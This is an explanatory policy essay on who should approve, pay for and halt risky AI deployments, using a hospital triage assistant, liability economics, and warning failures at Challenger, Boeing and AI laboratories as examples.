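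### Would licensed sign-off work for AI?

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes creating a profession of licensed AI builders. Building commercial AI products would require a licence, and the profession would set technical standards and discipline its own members. A narrower scheme would let anyone write the software but require a licensed person to sign before a high-risk system goes live. This is closer to the engineer's seal and would let far more people work without a licence.

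An earlier attempt to license software engineers had discouraging results. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. Only 81 people took it over five sittings, and the organisers dropped it in 2019. It failed mostly for lack of demand, because few software projects legally needed a licensed engineer's signature. Without that legal requirement, a licence gives an engineer little power to refuse unsafe work.

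The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and doubted it would make software more reliable. The objection is stronger for AI, because experts do not agree on how much testing is enough. A structural engineer can check a connection's strength against the building code, but there is no accepted limit on the share of urgent cases a triage tool can miss before it is unsafe. Without such standards, sign-off could depend on personal taste or become a formality.

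Bryan Choi, another law professor, offers a partial answer in *Software as a Profession* (2020). He argues that malpractice law is suited to fields where bad outcomes happen even when practitioners are careful, and that software is one of them. Courts could then judge developers as they judge doctors, by what competent colleagues do. The weakness is that a careless industry's customs set a low standard. In the Hyatt case, a statute and a building code allowed the court to disregard custom.

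A regulator could also start without agreement on everything. It could ask the signer to confirm that someone tested the exact version going live, broke down the results by patient group and compared them with a limit the hospital had set in advance.

Another objection is that large teams in several companies build modern AI, so no individual can vouch for all of it. Large buildings raise the same difficulty, and NSPE allows one engineer to take responsibility for coordinating an entire project if the qualified engineers who prepared each part have sealed that part. With AI, however, nobody may have sealed the model. Missouri exempted manufacturers' employees from licensing when they engineered their employer's products, which probably covered the staff at Havens Steel. A similar exemption would cover a model provider's engineers.

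NSPE also forbids engineers to sign documents "not prepared under their direction and control", and the integrator's engineer did not direct the model's training. She could honestly sign only for how the finished assistant performed in tests, and if the provider updates the model, her approval should be suspended until someone repeats those tests.

A signature can also make one employee a scapegoat. An engineer who has a week to review a system and whose bonus depends on the launch would be in much the same position as the pharmacists in the CVS complaint. The Walgreens settlement suggests a remedy, which is to make the employer responsible for giving the signer enough time and staff.

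Licensing also keeps people out of a field and can raise prices. Professional bodies have used safety to defend rules that mainly limited competition. NSPE, for example, once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, and a court order removed the ban from the code. A general licence for AI developers would create the same temptation to limit competition, and would be hard to apply to volunteers who publish free software. Requiring a licence only for the final approval of high-risk systems would reduce the cost, though small integrators would still have to hire someone licensed to sign.

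England's health service has long used a limited form of this idea. Its safety standards for health software require both the manufacturer and the organisation deploying the software to appoint a clinical safety officer, who reviews the hazards and approves the safety documents. The officer must be a registered clinician, such as a doctor or nurse, so the scheme didn't need a new profession, and officers already have a registration they could lose. The officer can withhold approval of the safety documents, but senior management makes the final decision to deploy.

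Consultants would need a different rule, because the hospital can go ahead without their signature. New York's rule for lawyers is a possible model. An AI consultant could have a duty to make reasonable inquiries before recommending a high-risk system, and to decline to recommend it if the answers, or the lack of them, showed that it was likely to be unsafe. In the triage case, the consultant would have to ask for the pilot results by patient group. The duty should also include the same protection for reasonable mistakes.

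## Who gains and who loses when a deployment is stopped?

Even if an AI consultant had a duty not to recommend an unsafe system, a client who wanted the system would still be paying its fees. Integrators and model providers face a similar conflict, because they earn much of their income from a deployment only if it goes ahead. If the system then harms people, contracts and insurance policies determine how much each company pays, and the people harmed usually bear the remaining losses.

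### How each party earns its money

Consultants usually charge for their time or agree a fixed fee, so they earn the same whether they recommend a system or advise against it. But the follow-on work is often worth more than the original fee. If the hospital network buys the triage assistant, the consultant may get a second contract to train the nurses and reorganise the emergency department. Some firms also tie their fees to results. McKinsey said in 2025 that about a quarter of its global fees came from such arrangements. A consultant paid a share of the network's savings earns nothing from the assistant if it never goes live.

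Customers commonly pay integrators in stages, with a large payment when the system goes live or the customer accepts it. England's National Programme for IT, which began in 2002 and was meant to give hospitals electronic records, paid its main suppliers only for systems that worked. This protected taxpayers from paying for software that was never delivered, but a supplier with months of unpaid work has a strong reason to argue that its system is ready. Some sellers of AI agents charge by result. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged $0.99 for each customer query its agent resolved. A seller paid this way earns more when its product works well, at least by its own definition of "resolved", but it also loses revenue every day the agent is off.

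Model providers mostly charge by how much text the model reads and writes. One hospital network contributes very little to a large provider's revenue, so if the provider knew about the missed emergencies, it could afford to lose the network's business.

Buyers hope to save money or treat more patients, and they often budget for the savings before making them. By the time the pilot ends, the network may have cut its budget for temporary nurses. The money it has already spent on the assistant should not affect the decision, but if the deployment is stopped, the executives who promised savings will have to explain why there are none. Some healthcare providers also earn money directly from using AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) gives the example of RadNet, an American chain of imaging centres that charges extra for an optional AI review of a mammogram.

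### Who pays after a failure

An injured patient can sue whichever companies are legally liable, and those companies then divide the cost according to their contracts. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 limited each side's liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and OpenAI's business terms had a similar cap. If the triage integrator paid its model provider $600,000 a year, it could normally recover no more than that from the provider, even if a faulty update had caused $40 million of harm. Both companies promised to defend business customers against claims that their models infringed copyright, but not against claims by injured patients. OpenAI's 2023 terms required customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims about applications the customers had built.

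These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand cannot use a contract term to avoid paying someone the agent injures, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The directive does not cover lost money, so companies have more freedom to leave those losses with customers. On 13 October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent.

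Some insurers have also started to withdraw cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under one of them, a business's general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury or property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms, which excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. Other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, back a policy that the start-up Armilla began selling in 2025. It covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment.

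Whether insurance makes a company careless depends on what the insurer can observe. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that insurers who can see how careful a customer is can charge careful customers less, which preserves the incentive to take care. When insurers can't see this, customers generally end up with partial cover and bear some of the loss themselves. A policy that excludes AI-related losses leaves the customer to bear all of them. That should make a wealthy hospital network more cautious, but it may have little effect on a small integrator, which can't lose more than it owns (economists call such a company "judgment-proof").

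### Model providers move into integration

Model providers increasingly build customers' systems themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic employ "forward deployed engineers", who work alongside a customer's staff. In May 2026 OpenAI set up the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns, to do this on a larger scale. Its partners include consultancies and integrators. The same month, Anthropic announced a services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs.

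Providers have also formed alliances with the firms that advise their customers. In October 2025 Deloitte said it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 staff, and in December Accenture announced plans to train about 30,000 people to use it. In February 2026 OpenAI announced alliances with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini.

A provider that also acts as integrator could fix the triage assistant's model directly, but the network would have no separate company that might refuse to deploy it. If the provider's engineers doubted that the assistant was safe, they would have to persuade their employer to stop, even though it earned money from both the project and the use of the model.

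The alliances bias consultants towards deployment. A consultancy allied with several providers may compare their models fairly, because it can earn money whichever one the client chooses, but it earns much less if the client chooses none. The network should therefore worry less about whether its consultant favours one provider than about whether it would ever advise against deployment. The source of a reviewer's income can affect its findings. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

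### The triage assistant in figures

Suppose the deployment would earn the hospital network $4 million, the integrator $1 million and the model provider $0.5 million, after ordinary costs. The assistant has a 20% chance of causing $40 million of harm to patients. For simplicity, assume that patients gain nothing from it and that everyone knows these figures.

Economists often assume that companies are risk-neutral, that is, they care only about the average result. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of a 10% chance of paying $100,000, which a risk-neutral party treats as a certain cost of $10,000. Here the expected harm is 20% × $40 million = $8 million. The three companies together would gain $5.5 million, so the deployment does more harm than good and should stop.

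Now suppose that patients' claims recover only $14.6 million of the $40 million. The network pays the claims, then recovers $2 million from the integrator and $0.6 million from the provider, the most its contracts allow, so it loses $12 million. Multiplying each loss by 20% gives expected costs of $2.4 million for the network, $0.4 million for the integrator and $0.12 million for the provider. All three still expect to profit, so they go ahead.

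The first row of the table shows this result. The other rows show what happens if the companies pay for all the harm in equal shares.

| Expected net gain, in $ millions | Buyer | Integrator | Model provider | Patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, capped contracts | +1.60 | +0.60 | +0.38 | −5.08 | −2.50 |
| 20% risk, all harm split equally | +1.33 | −1.67 | −2.17 | 0 | −2.50 |
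| 8% risk, all harm split equally | +2.93 | −0.07 | −0.57 | 0 | +2.30 |

At a 20% risk, equal shares of the harm would make the integrator and the provider refuse, which is the right outcome. At an 8% risk, the expected harm is only $3.2 million and deployment is worthwhile, but both suppliers would still refuse at their current fees. The network could persuade them by paying about $0.63 million more in total, and it would still gain substantially. At a 20% risk, persuading them would take $3.83 million above their current fees, which is more than the network stands to gain. So if the companies bear all the harm and can renegotiate their fees, they deploy the assistant only when it is worthwhile.

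Abolishing the liability caps alone would not stop the dangerous version. If claimants still recovered only $14.6 million, the three companies' combined expected cost would be $2.92 million, well below their combined gain of $5.5 million. However they shared that cost, they could adjust the fees so that all three profited. Claimants would have to recover more than $27.5 million, about 69% of the harm, before the companies had a joint reason to stop.

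Many injured people receive no compensation. A patient has no financial reason to sue if suing would cost more than she could win, and one who doesn't know that software ranked her may never consider it. In his 2005 survey, Shavell cites estimates that administering the American liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing businesses. If a regulator moves part of the businesses' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to make up for it, and neither side's profits or safety spending change. If the regulator adds new liability, safety spending usually rises where the money can prevent accidents. Where it can't, the extra cost reduces profits and may lead the companies to spend less on safety.

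This result depends on free bargaining over both fees and the businesses' safety spending. A small integrator that must accept a large provider's standard terms may be unable to renegotiate, in which case the division of liability does matter.

### Taking care and deciding not to deploy

Shavell uses a simple example to show how liability affects the care a company takes. An accident would cause a loss of 100, and the company can choose how much to spend on preventing it. The last column extends his example to a company that pays only half of each loss:

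| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Company's expected total cost if it pays the whole loss | Company's expected total cost if it pays half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10% | 13 | 8 |
| 6 | 8% | 14 | 10 |

A company that pays the whole loss faces the same costs as society, so it will spend 3, the cheapest choice for both. A company that pays only half the loss will spend nothing. Jacob notes, writing about industrial accidents, that liability can therefore be less effective when several companies influence the same risk and share the damages.

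Negligence law can avoid this problem, because a company that takes reasonable care does not have to pay damages. Suppose two companies must each spend 20 to prevent a loss of 100, and a court would make the first pay 90% of the damages if both were careless. The first company would rather spend 20 than pay 90. The second would then owe the whole 100 if it were careless, so it also spends 20. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem, 2014) uses this example to show that the division of damages makes no difference under negligence if courts set the right standard of care. Courts have few settled standards of care for AI.

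Strict liability makes the division of damages matter more, because being careful does not excuse either company. In another of their examples, two manufacturers each supply one component, and the finished product causes a loss of 90 only if both components are defective. Each component has a two-thirds chance of being defective, which its manufacturer can reduce to one-third by spending 16 on care. Total expected cost is lowest when exactly one manufacturer takes care, but neither wants to be the one. If both are careless, each expects to pay 20. If one takes care and pays a third of any damages, it expects to pay 22.67, made up of 6.67 in damages and 16 for care.

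If an AI provider and an integrator could each catch the other's mistakes, each could be tempted to save money on testing and rely on the other. Guttel and Leshem find that when one company's care is useful only if the other is careful too, both may instead take too much care as they compete to reduce their share of the damages. Dillbary (2013), in *Tortfest*, argues that dividing liability among several companies can sometimes make society better off, although critics usually say it causes accidents.

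Deciding whether to deploy a system at all raises a different problem. Shavell distinguishes how carefully someone does an activity from how much of it they do. A driver can obey every traffic law and still create more risk by driving twice as far. Under negligence law, drivers who take reasonable care don't pay for the accidents that still happen, so they have too little reason to drive less. Strict liability gives them more reason to drive less because it makes them pay for those accidents too.

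The triage network is in the same position as the careful driver. Let *b* be its gain from using the assistant, *x* the cost of testing and supervising it properly, and *ph* the expected harm that remains. Deployment is worthwhile if *b* > *x* + *ph*, and under strict liability the network would apply that test. If negligence law requires only proper testing and supervision, the network will deploy whenever *b* > *x*, and the patients will bear *ph*. A court could find that using the assistant at all was negligent, as Hand's formula allows. But Shavell notes that courts mostly judge how much care someone took, perhaps because it is hard to determine how much of an activity is too much. An ordinary negligence rule may therefore make deployments more careful without leading to many refusals.

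### Does it pay a model provider to spend on safety?

Tsoy examines why a model provider might invest in safety even if it is not liable for accidents. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. It then negotiates fees with its business customers, who can add their own safety training before competing for sales. A safer model causes its customers fewer costly accidents, so they will pay more for it.

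However, the provider receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a fixed subscription fee and its customers also pay for some safety training. The provider's bargaining power, *φ*, is the share of the gains from a deal that it can win in negotiations, and *ρ*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well its training data suits the customers' tasks. In Tsoy's formulas, the provider uses a fraction *φ*<sup>1/(1−*ρ*)</sup> of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit, which is a quarter if both *φ* and *ρ* are 0.5. Its customers would be better off paying it to use more safety data, but each negotiates separately and none wants to pay for a benefit that also goes to its rivals.

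Tsoy finds that a provider invests more in safety if it charges a subscription than if it charges by use, which is how most companies sell access to their models.

His analysis covers frequent, less serious errors that more training data can reduce, such as bad advice from a travel company's chatbot. He excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that customers are alike and regulators enforce rules perfectly. The analysis is therefore more useful for predicting whether a provider will improve a model than whether it will withhold a dangerous one.

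### Why a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a safety rule can make an AI product less safe if it applies only to the integrator, the company that adapts the model. In the paper's simplest economic model, the provider and the integrator agree how to split the revenue. The provider then makes the AI model safer, and the integrator improves it further. A safer product brings in more revenue, but each improvement costs more than the last.

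The table applies their formulas to a case where the companies split the revenue equally. Revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Safety added by provider | Safety added by integrator | Final safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Integrator must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
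| Provider must reach 0.5 and integrator 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without the law, if the provider did nothing, the integrator would raise safety only to 0.25 and both would lose revenue. Once the law requires the integrator to reach 0.49, the provider can leave all the safety work to the integrator. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was before the law, and the integrator earns almost nothing.

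Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will have this effect however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The proof covers products that differ only in safety and have costs of this form. A rule cannot backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have chosen anyway. If the law also sets a high enough standard for the provider, both companies can earn more than they would with no rule, because each can rely on the other to do its part. The EU's high-risk duties fall mainly on integrators and buyers, so the risk of backfiring is a reason not to set those standards too low.

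The integrator's ability to refuse also gives it some protection. If the law required only the integrator to meet a standard, and set it at 1, the integrator would lose money unless the provider contributed about 0.29. The provider would have to contribute that much to keep the integrator from refusing, since neither earns anything without a product. But it would have no reason to contribute more, so the integrator would only break even.

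In Tsoy's analysis, minimum safety rules do not backfire. A rule that requires less safety than business customers would choose anyway changes nothing. A stricter rule increases safety spending, though it may also lead customers not to use AI. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler assumptions about costs and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree how to split the revenue before the provider does its work, so the provider can do less and keep the same share. In Tsoy's, they negotiate fees afterwards, so a provider with a less safe model gets less money.

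Both situations occur in practice. An integrator that chooses a finished model from a price list is closer to Tsoy's version. An alliance that agrees to share revenue from models the provider has not yet built is closer to Laufer's, so backfiring is a greater concern there.

### When more liability leads clinicians to use AI less

A doctor can also refuse to use an AI tool for an individual patient. Luan and colleagues study a doctor who chooses between two treatments and can consult an AI tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. A 2024 US rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal funds from using such tools in ways that discriminate. In the study, the doctor must pay if she follows the tool's advice and it is wrong for a patient in that group. The tool's developer is not liable but earns a fee each time she uses it.

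The doctor consults the tool only when she is unsure enough for its advice to be worth the cost. Suppose the right treatment is worth 1 to the patient, the tool is right 80% of the time for the disadvantaged group, and using it costs 0.05 net of what the doctor earns. If every level of confidence is equally common, she uses it for 50% of the group. If a wrong answer also costs her 0.2 in liability, she uses it for only 42%.

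The developer then loses fees, which gives it a reason to improve the tool for that group. If accuracy rises to 85%, the doctor uses it for 54% of the group, more than before she faced any liability. Luan and colleagues find that, under some conditions, increasing liability first reduces use and then raises it. If liability is high enough, the developer switches to a tool that is equally accurate for everyone.

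This pattern appears only when the developer's fee is in a middle range. If the fee is too low, improving the tool isn't worth the cost, so use keeps falling until the developer switches design or gives up on the group. If the fee is too high, the developer improves the tool so much that use rises from the start. The study assumes that the doctor knows how accurate the tool is for each group, but the triage nurses may not know this.

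The result shows why the integrator's payment terms matter after go-live. If the hospital pays for each patient the assistant ranks, the integrator loses income when nurses stop using the assistant for the badly served group, so it has a reason to fix the problem. If the hospital paid the full amount at go-live, the integrator loses no money when the nurses stop.

### Reputation, repeat business and competition

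Companies also lose money when a failure damages their reputation. In the triage example with capped contracts, the integrator expects to gain $0.6 million from deploying, after allowing for claims. With a 20% chance of harm, it would refuse if a failure would cost it more than $3 million in future profits. That threshold is $1.9 million for the model provider and $8 million for the network. A large model provider could easily lose $1.9 million if other hospitals cancelled their contracts.

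These losses depend on customers learning about the failure and blaming the right company. If that happens only half the time, the loss has to be twice as large to have the same effect. The problem of many hands therefore weakens the incentive from reputation as well as from legal liability. A provider whose name doesn't appear on the triage assistant may escape most of the blame.

Consultants can suffer bad publicity even when they owe little money. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government that contained errors produced with the help of AI. The refund was trivial for a firm of that size, and the worldwide press coverage probably did it more harm.

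The prospect of repeat business can give an integrator reasons both to refuse and to deploy. An integrator that hopes to work with the network for ten years has a reason to prevent an early disaster, but also a reason not to annoy the executives who will award the next contract, especially if they think it is being overcautious. Refusing costs the integrator money immediately, while the harm prevented may never become visible.

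Competition can encourage companies to spend more on safety. Tsoy finds that competing companies generally spend more on it than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. But very strong competition can reduce profits so much that companies invest less in safety in total.

Patients who arrive by ambulance can't compare hospitals' triage software, so competition for patients puts little pressure on the network. But the network can compare integrators before signing a contract and ask each one for its miss rates by patient group. It could also agree to make the go-live payment even if the integrator recommends a delay, as long as the integrator provides evidence for it. The integrator would then lose much less by saying the assistant isn't ready.

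## How do warnings get lost before they reach someone who can act?

Even if a contract paid the integrator for an honest delay, its managers could recommend a delay only if they knew about the problem. In the triage case, the warning starts with the nurse who reviews the pilot results. It has to pass through her manager, the project manager and the executive responsible for the project before it reaches the chief executive, who can stop the launch. It also has to reach the integrator and the model provider if they are to fix the fault. Anyone along the way can keep quiet, tone the message down, demand proof, or listen and carry on anyway. A confidentiality clause can also stop the warning from leaving a company.

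Modest losses at each step add up. If the nurse and the three people above her each have an 80% chance of passing the warning on intact, the chief executive has a 0.8<sup>4</sup> = 41% chance of receiving it intact. If the nurse could instead tell a safety officer who reports directly to the chief executive, only two people would have to pass it on, and the chance would be 64%.

### Why people keep quiet

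Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the *mum effect*. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) describes an experiment on it involving a troubled software project. The researchers varied how much damage silence would cause and how much wrongdoing participants had seen. Increasing either made participants more likely to think that someone ought to report the problem. Those who thought so felt more responsible for reporting it, which made them less reluctant to do so.

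When other researchers repeated the experiment almost exactly, they found the opposite at the last step. Participants who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command. So even a nurse with a strong sense of duty may avoid telling her manager, which is a reason to give her someone else to tell.

*'Why didn't somebody tell me?'*, by Keil, Smith and colleagues, found that people were more willing to report bad news in an organisation that welcomed it, and less willing if they could easily hide the problem from senior managers. The problem with the triage assistant is easy to hide because the chief executive has seen only the 3.8% average.

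*Reporting bad news on software projects* (Keil, Im and Mähring, 2007) describes a role-playing experiment in the United States and South Korea. American participants were more willing to report a problem when they could blame somebody else for it, but this made no significant difference to the Koreans. If American workplaces follow the same pattern, hospital staff who can blame a fault on the integrator may report it more readily than the integrator's engineers would, because the engineers would have to criticise their own work.

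Participants in these experiments risked nothing by speaking up, whereas a nurse could lose her job. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what influences silence than of how common it is. Even people whose job is to report problems sometimes keep quiet. In one survey, auditors of computer projects gave an average score of 4.13 out of 5 to the statement that detecting and reporting failing projects was part of their role. In separate interviews, some auditors explained why they had chosen not to report.

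### Softening the message

Managers who do report a problem often make it sound smaller. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed software project managers about their status reports and found that managers biased 60% of the reports. The bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so about 40% of all reports made a project look better than its manager believed it was.

A warning can get lost without anyone lying. The triage project manager can truthfully report an overall miss rate of 3.8% with "some variation between patient groups", and the executive above may shorten that to "accuracy on target" for the board.

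Researchers who reviewed 14 of their own studies for the *MIT Sloan Management Review* concluded that executives can't rely on staff to report a project's problems accurately, according to a summary by Working Capital Review. They also warned that aggressive auditing doesn't solve this, since staff can withhold information from auditors too, and that putting a senior executive in charge may make misreporting worse. Hospitals often give an important project a powerful sponsor to get it attention, but staff may be less willing to bring bad news to someone with that much power.

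### Having to prove that a launch is unsafe

On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints. The company advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers questioned the advice, and Thiokol asked for about five minutes to confer privately. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, later told the Presidential Commission investigating the accident that the company came back after about half an hour, called the evidence inconclusive and recommended a launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

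Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. In a normal review, the contractor had to show that its rocket was ready. Thiokol likewise said later that it had changed its mind because its engineers could not prove that flying in colder weather was dangerous.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The discussion that night focused on flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission later compared all 24 earlier flights for which it had data. The O-rings had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the strength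 of the evidence because the commission chose the dividing line after the accident, but "inconclusive" was still a poor description of the data.

The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about Thiokol's original written advice or its engineers' continuing opposition. It thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if they had known all the facts. They also did not understand that Rockwell, which built the orbiter, thought ice on the launch pad made a launch unsafe. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald discovered at the launch site that a NASA manager who had joined the call had not passed the engineers' concerns on to other officials. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts that Thiokol staff had been discussing problems with the joints for years.

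The burden of proof can also decide whether an AI system goes live. Suppose the triage pilot included only five emergencies from the badly served group, and the assistant missed one. The integrator could fairly call that inconclusive, because even an assistant with a true miss rate of 2% would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>) of missing at least one emergency in five. But the pilot doesn't show that the assistant is safe either. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, the hospital would need 59 emergencies from that group without a miss, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. So the assistant goes live if the nurse must prove it is dangerous, but waits for a larger pilot if the integrator must prove it is safe.

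### Listening and carrying on

A warning can also reach the right person and change nothing. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) calls a decision maker's reluctance to hear bad news the *deaf effect*.

*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants were more likely to ignore a warning if the person giving it did not seem credible or had no assigned role in reporting problems. They considered such warnings less relevant and the project less risky. Men perceived less risk than women did and ignored warnings more often.

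*An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) found that decision makers also ignored more warnings when they overestimated their control over events or saw the organisation as highly political. An executive who sees the organisation this way may assume that a warning comes from a rival who wants the project to fail.

These findings support giving a named person the job of reporting on the pilot. The hospital's executive might disregard a count of missed emergencies that a nurse made on her own initiative, yet accept the same figure from an appointed safety officer. But an official role gives little protection if the officer's employer wants a different answer.

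### Boeing's in-house inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft meet safety rules. These employees know the aircraft well and have an official duty to the FAA, but Boeing pays them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure" (The New Daily, 2020).

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, and considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the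 committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, urged Boeing in 2018 to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. He later testified that when he said the military would stop in such circumstances, the head of the 737 programme replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Investigators traced the crashes mainly to the design of MCAS, so a halt might not have prevented them. The House committee also found that managers at the FAA, the regulator, had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

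Congress responded in 2020 by making it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with these representatives. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $6.6 million in penalties, partly for unduly pressuring them. That year the FAA interviewed 32 of about 1,400 employees involved in the programme, and 11 voiced concerns, though the interviews were too few to show how common the problem was (Aviacionaldia (2021)). A Senate Commerce Committee document describes a similar conflict at the engine maker GE, where one employee had to prepare engines for tests that he then conducted on the FAA's behalf.

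Conditions at Boeing seem to have improved, but slowly. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that 24.1% of respondents to a later survey, commissioned by Boeing, expressed some concern about pressure or retaliation. That survey may not have asked the same questions as the 2016 one, so the two percentages are hard to compare. The FAA's expert panel report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, concluded in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference. But it found that Boeing could still retaliate, particularly through how it set the representatives' pay and ranked staff for layoffs.

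An integrator that appoints an employee to approve its own AI system should expect the same difficulty, even if the law forbids her manager from pressuring her.

### What AI staff describe

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in 19 organisations. The interviewees described companies that acted mostly in response to outside pressure, such as bad press, and said it was often unclear who was accountable for a problem. Their employers' performance targets seldom rewarded work to prevent harm. In such a company, staff who find a fault before it attracts outside pressure will have trouble getting it fixed.

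Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found further obstacles in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study of staff responsible for bringing ethics into product development. Their companies concentrated on launches and measured progress in numbers, which made ethical concerns hard to prioritise. Frequent reorganisations also separated these staff from the colleagues who trusted them. The deaf-effect experiments make that loss more significant, because staff in a newly formed team have to re-establish their credibility before anyone listens to them.

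Engineers outside the ethics teams face similar limits. *It's about Power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had identified themselves. Many had already recognised a problem, so training them to notice harm would have helped little. They could not resolve it, either because they could not afford to lose their jobs or because their employers had reasons to continue.

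The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed often thought of a system as a set of modules. Each team was responsible for making its own module work as specified, and left responsibility for any harm to whoever built another part or used the finished product. A warning about how two modules interact may then have no obvious recipient.

These studies rely on people who agreed to talk, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk. The studies are good evidence of how warnings fail, but they can't show what share of warnings fail.

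### Warnings from inside the AI laboratories

Employees of the companies that train the most capable models made several warnings public in autumn 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. He argued that both companies' safety work was inadequate, and that researchers who recognised the danger kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes clear that he did not call the safety work fake.

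Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said the company did not yet have a plan for making vastly superhuman AI safe. So Coxon's warning had reached a senior person who believed it. On Coxon's account, competition keeps the laboratories going, and a better reporting channel would not change that.

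David Robinson left OpenAI in early October after leading the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which have layers of backup so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. OpenAI also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, it cancelled the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests, so some warnings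 there do lead to action.

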